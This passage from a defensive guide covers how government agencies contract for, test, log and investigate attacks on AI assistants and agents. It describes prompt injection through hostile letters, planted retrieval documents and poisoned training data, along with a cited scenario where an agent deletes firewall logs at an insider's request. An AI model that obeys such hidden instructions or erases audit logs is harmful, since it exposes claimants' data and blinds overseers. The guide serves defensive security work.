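Yet their guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Such work is hard to describe as low-risk. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how many government agents already exceed the recommended limit.

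One way to reconcile these passages is to treat the limit as the starting point and the other safeguards as conditions for going beyond it. The guidance supports this reading by recommending that organisations introduce agents in phases and expand their access only as evaluations justify it. But it also says that agents approved for low-risk tasks must not be able to move into higher-risk activities on their own, so the organisation itself has to decide on any expansion.

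Taken literally, the limit would rule out many uses that appeal to agencies. An agent that only sorts a benefits office's post into queues can do little damage, but the letters contain medical and financial details, so the task is sensitive. An agent that books meeting rooms would probably be allowed, as long as it can't read the invitations.

An agency can write the limit into its risk criteria as a default. The post-sorting agent would then need a recorded exception. The risk owner would explain in it why the benefit justifies the access, list what the agent can read and change, and set a date to review the exception. This would stop an experiment from becoming a sensitive service without anyone deciding it should, though it would not make the agent safe.

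## Buying, testing, monitoring and responding to incidents

An agency approves an AI system on the evidence it has at the time. Afterwards, the supplier may replace the model, staff may add documents, and attackers may improve their methods. The approval stays meaningful only if the agency keeps getting information about the system, retests it, and can act quickly when something goes wrong.

### What US agencies can ask of a supplier

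The benefits office can't inspect the commercial model behind its assistant, so most of what it knows about the model comes through its contract. US federal agencies now have standard terms for this. After two rounds of public comment, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, issued clause 552.239-7001. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives 19 October as the clause's effective date and reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

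According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature. It does not cover a conventional fraud model, so an agency buying one has to write its own terms on poisoned data.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes several of the clause's duties and their qualifications. The table combines these with points from Will and Wiley.

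| Subject | The supplier's duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes outputs less truthful within seven days | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change |
| Replacement models | Offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | "Reasonable efforts" only |
| Testing | Let the government run automated tests on the system as deployed | "Best efforts" to supply the tools |
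| Logs | Provide a summary of intermediate actions, model choices and retrieval sources | Only functions that the system performs and records |
| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | An attack may not violate the clause |
| End of contract | Delete government data, including fine-tuned weights and search indexes, and document the deletion | Deletion can destroy evidence of poisoning |

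The June draft required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). If the supplier reports a problem seven days after noticing it, a weakened model can keep reading claimants' letters in the meantime. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, but it first has to know about the problem.

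The draft also required notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affected the handling of government data, followed by daily updates. An agency could copy that wording and define "incident" to include a successful injection, even if the product worked as designed. The agency should also specify whose discovery starts the 72-hour period. If the model's developer has 72 hours to tell the company that sold the assistant, and that company has another 72 hours to tell the agency, the agency can wait six days to find out.

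An agency's own specification should also require records of where the training data came from and injection test results for the whole service. The clause already lets agencies ask for testing methods related to political bias (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*), so asking how a supplier tests for injection would be a small step.

### What suppliers resist

Many government contractors sell products built on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of such contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that its members can't make model providers change their audit logging, restrict human access to data or disclose intermediate steps. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor whose provider refuses to cooperate. It also wanted contractors to keep ownership of security logs and usage data that contain no government data.

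The association is probably right about who has the bargaining power. But excusing the contractor leaves the risk with the agency and the public, so before signing, the agency needs to find out what the provider will refuse. For example, a refusal to provide logs matters less if the agency runs the software around the model, because it can then log every prompt and tool call itself. With a fully hosted product, it depends on the supplier's logs.

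The final clause gives suppliers some of what they wanted. For example, if another company controls when a model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor model.

Will reports that the clause's duties now pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, regardless of who wrote the model. That makes sense for privacy but leaves a gap for poisoning, because a developer that publishes a model for others to run may never handle government data, even though the poison may have entered through its training data.

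Zava advises seeing evidence that each right can be exercised before relying on it. During a pilot, the office could request one log summary, run one test on the live configuration and ask for a sample deletion record. A supplier that can't meet these requests while trying to win a customer is unlikely to meet them during an incident.

### What Ireland advises its public bodies

The effect of Ireland's guidelines depends on what each public body writes into its contracts. NCSC-IE recommends putting security requirements in the procurement specification instead of raising them after choosing a supplier. Its questions cover the underlying model provider and any other company that processes the data. NCSC-IE also asks whether contracts set deadlines for incident notices, limit the use of data for training and require suppliers to disclose vulnerabilities.

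One worked example is a department of about 500 staff that buys a browser-based assistant. The department checks the supplier's security certificates and reads the reports behind them, then runs a four-week pilot with a small group. Once the assistant is in use, staff check every month that the setting that keeps the department's data out of model training is still on, because an update could reset it even if the contract promises that protection.

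NCSC-IE also refers buyers to the EU's model contract clauses for AI and expects further advice under a forthcoming national procurement strategy. US agencies have more definite deadlines, but the Irish questions cover suppliers further up the supply chain, so an agency elsewhere could use both.

### Designing an injection test

A useful test targets the product the agency will use, with the same instructions, tools, filters and permissions. Testing the bare model through a separate connection can give a very different result. The office copies its assistant and fills the copy with invented claimants, so a successful attack harms nobody.

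Before testing, the office writes down what counts as a failure. Some test letters contain instructions to do something harmless that software can recognise, such as inserting a made-up phone number into the draft. Others contain instructions to reveal another claimant's address or call a tool the assistant doesn't need. Staff read a sample of the results, because a draft can be misleading without containing the phone number.

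The office then has to decide how many trials to run. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent trials all end without a success is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

With no failures in 300 trials, the office can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 1%.

The office's risk assessment needs a lower rate. Its limit of a 10% annual chance that a distorted reply reaches a claimant requires a success rate below about 0.53%, assuming 200 hostile letters and caseworkers who miss one distorted draft in ten. The number of trials needed to support that depends on how many attacks succeed in the test:

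| Successful attacks in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.53% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 570 |
| 1 | About 900 |
| 2 | About 1,200 |

A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, the figure the office used when it accepted the risk, would complete 570 trials without a failure only about 6% of the time. To pass reliably, the assistant needs a failure rate well below the limit. Otherwise, the office must run many more trials or accept less certainty.

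The calculation also assumes independent trials. Suppose the office writes 19 letters and runs each 30 times, and each letter either always works or never does. It then has 570 results but only 19 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 15%. Varying the wording, goal and hiding place is therefore usually more informative than repeating the same letter. Some repetition is still necessary because a model can respond differently to identical text.

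Running more trials doesn't protect against attacks that the testers didn't think of. In CAISI's January 2025 exercise, the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An agency that tried only the existing attacks could have measured their success rate very precisely and still missed the new one.

The office can copy CAISI's method on a small scale by developing attacks on some of its tasks and testing them on others. This shows whether the attacks work in general or only on the tasks used to develop them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend varying the available tools and level of autonomy, and warn that many current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording.

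### Testing for planted documents

A planted document needs a different test, because the assistant should normally repeat what a document says. The office mainly needs to know whether a false document can get into the store and how soon someone would notice.

The office writes 20 false policy documents, each on a different subject, and submits them to a copy of the store through the ordinary approval process. Reviewers know that a test will happen but not when. If they stop 17, the other three enter the copy.

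Testers then ask about each of the three subjects in several wordings and record whether the assistant retrieved the false document, repeated it and cited it. The subjects should include obscure ones, because the assistant has few genuine documents to retrieve on them. Finally, testers run the weekly policy questions. If these reveal only one of the three false documents, the office's list of questions has gaps.

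### When to test again

NCSC-IE advises retesting after model updates and after changes to the system prompt or datasets. Any other change that calls for a new risk assessment is also a reason to retest.

The US clause gives an agency 15 or 30 days to compare an old model with its replacement, which is useful only if the agency has its tests ready. Running 570 automated trials at one minute each takes less than ten hours, but writing them from scratch could take the whole period. The agency should also own the test cases and the method of judging results. If the supplier has seen the cases, it may have trained the new model to pass them.

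Zava gives a recent example of why the testing software matters too. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on the same day. A team that used Evals to compare models would have had to move its tests while evaluating a replacement model.

### What to log and what to look for

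David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. This could include the model's full input and output, its use of tools and its calls to other software. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal it before it succeeds.

| What to record | Sign of a possible attack |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the source of each part | Hidden text, or a letter that gives instructions to an AI system |
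| Retrieved documents | A new document that appears in answers to many unrelated questions |
| Output | An unfamiliar link or phone number, or a draft that ignores the caseworker's request |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | Repeated refusals, or a call that the task did not require |
| Saved notes and changes to permissions | A note that the assistant saved while reading outside text |
| Versions of the model and system prompt | A sudden change in behaviour without a new version |
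| A predictive model's scores | Approved claims that share an odd phrase, address or representative |

Removing a permission also makes attacks easier to notice. Now that the office has removed the assistant's permission to edit case records, none of its legitimate tasks involve editing them, so even one attempted edit in the case system's log is worth investigating. Before the change, that attempt would have been lost among thousands of genuine edits.

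Attackers may try to erase the evidence. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has permission. The guidance recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

Storage is a minor problem for a simple assistant. If the office handles 10,000 letters a year and each produces a 20,000-token prompt, the text takes up less than one gigabyte. Agents are harder to monitor because a single task can involve many steps and the same text may appear in each. According to the guidance, this volume and repetition make it hard to find the important events.

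### Keeping logs without building a second case file

A full log of a benefits assistant contains claimants' medical and financial details, so the log is a target for attackers. Data protection law generally requires an agency to delete personal data it no longer needs, but public records law may require it to keep the records behind a decision. Investigators would prefer to keep everything, because they can't know in advance which letter they will need.

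The office can reduce this conflict by keeping two logs. The first holds the full prompts and outputs for 90 days, and only a few investigators have access to it. The second, kept for several years, records only the time, the model version, the tool calls, and the identifier and hash of each document the assistant read. It doesn't need a copy of the original letter, which is already in the case file. The hash shows whether the letter in the file has changed since the assistant read it.

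This works only if the office keeps old versions of its policy documents. The smaller record can still contain personal data, since a tool call may include a name or address, so the office needs legal advice on how long to keep the record. It also needs a way to stop automatic deletion as soon as staff suspect an attack.

### Recognising and containing an attack

Caseworkers may notice an attack before monitoring software detects it, so they need a simple way to report strange output. In NCSC-IE's examples, the department uses its existing IT service desk for these reports and extends its policy on vulnerability reports from outsiders to cover AI. In the chatbot example, named staff have authority to suspend the system, and the public and internal versions have separate kill switches.

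The first steps depend on the kind of attack:

| | Prompt injection | Planted document | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely first sign | An odd draft or a refused tool call | Wrong answers on one subject | An odd pattern across many decisions |
| First step | Switch off the assistant's tools and outside links | Take the document out of the search index | Stop retraining and send affected cases to staff |
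| Evidence to keep | The original letter, full prompt and tool calls | The document, its upload record and the answers that used it | The training records, model version and decisions |
| How far back to look | The first letter with similar text | The day the system indexed the document | The day the poisoned model came into use |

Staff should copy the evidence before they clean up, because deleting a hostile letter or document may remove the only example of the attack. The agency should restore a clean version of a poisoned model later, once it knows which data to exclude.

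The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is faster than waiting for a person to respond, but an attacker could disable the service by sending letters that trigger the rules. The office could first restrict the assistant only for the affected case, then switch off its tools everywhere if the same text appears in other cases.

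### Investigating what happened

To confirm a suspected injection, investigators replay the letter in an isolated copy of the assistant. One harmless replay proves little. If the letter works 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 replays will all fail to reproduce the attack. By the three-over-n rule, investigators need about 60 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

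Investigators cannot rely on the assistant's explanation of its own behaviour. The US clause describes the log summary it requires as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Investigators also have to be careful about using another AI tool to summarise the hostile letter, because the hidden command might work on that tool too.

They then search for similar letters, check every tool call made while the text was in the prompt and look for saved notes based on it. For a planted document, they use the logs to list the affected answers and the upload record to find which account added the document. That account may belong to an employee whose password someone stole.

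A poisoned fraud model is the hardest to investigate, because investigators have to connect a pattern in its decisions to particular training records. They can look for a phrase or representative that suspicious claims share with the training data, then retrain a copy of the model without the matching records and see whether the pattern disappears. If it does, those records caused the problem, but this does not prove that anyone intended it, because labelling mistakes could produce the same pattern.

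### Whom to tell

The supplier needs to know about an attack early, since it may be able to block it for other customers. NCSC-IE recommends agreeing a joint procedure in advance, with named contacts and a clear division of work. It also advises public bodies to work out beforehand which kinds of incident they must report under the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its cybersecurity directive (NIS2), so that staff don't have to study the law during an emergency.

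These laws require reports on different kinds of incident. An injection that sends a case file to a stranger is a breach of personal data. A false appeal deadline may not expose data or interrupt a service, so the office may have no duty to report it under GDPR or NIS2. It should still contact every claimant who received the wrong date in time for them to appeal.

Other agencies that use the same product also benefit from a warning, especially if it includes the text of the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sharing such information and point to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for ways to do it. The office should first remove personal data, then send the text in a form that the recipient's AI tools won't read automatically.

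### Why poisoning may come to light years later

An injection usually takes effect soon after the system reads it, although a false note in an agent's memory can delay the harm. Poisoned training data has no effect until the model is next retrained, and a backdoor can stay inactive much longer.

Suppose a criminal group files its small, genuine claims in March 2027. The agency retrains its fraud model the following January, and the group begins to file large false claims in March 2028. An auditor notices the pattern that autumn, 18 months after the poisoned data arrived. By then, the full logs from 2027 no longer exist, and the supplier that trained the model may have lost the contract.

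The agency should therefore keep training records for the life of the models built on them, plus the time allowed for appeals. When a supplier's contract ends, the US clause requires the supplier to delete government data and custom models, including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that may need to investigate later should get its own copy of the training records and model before the supplier deletes them.
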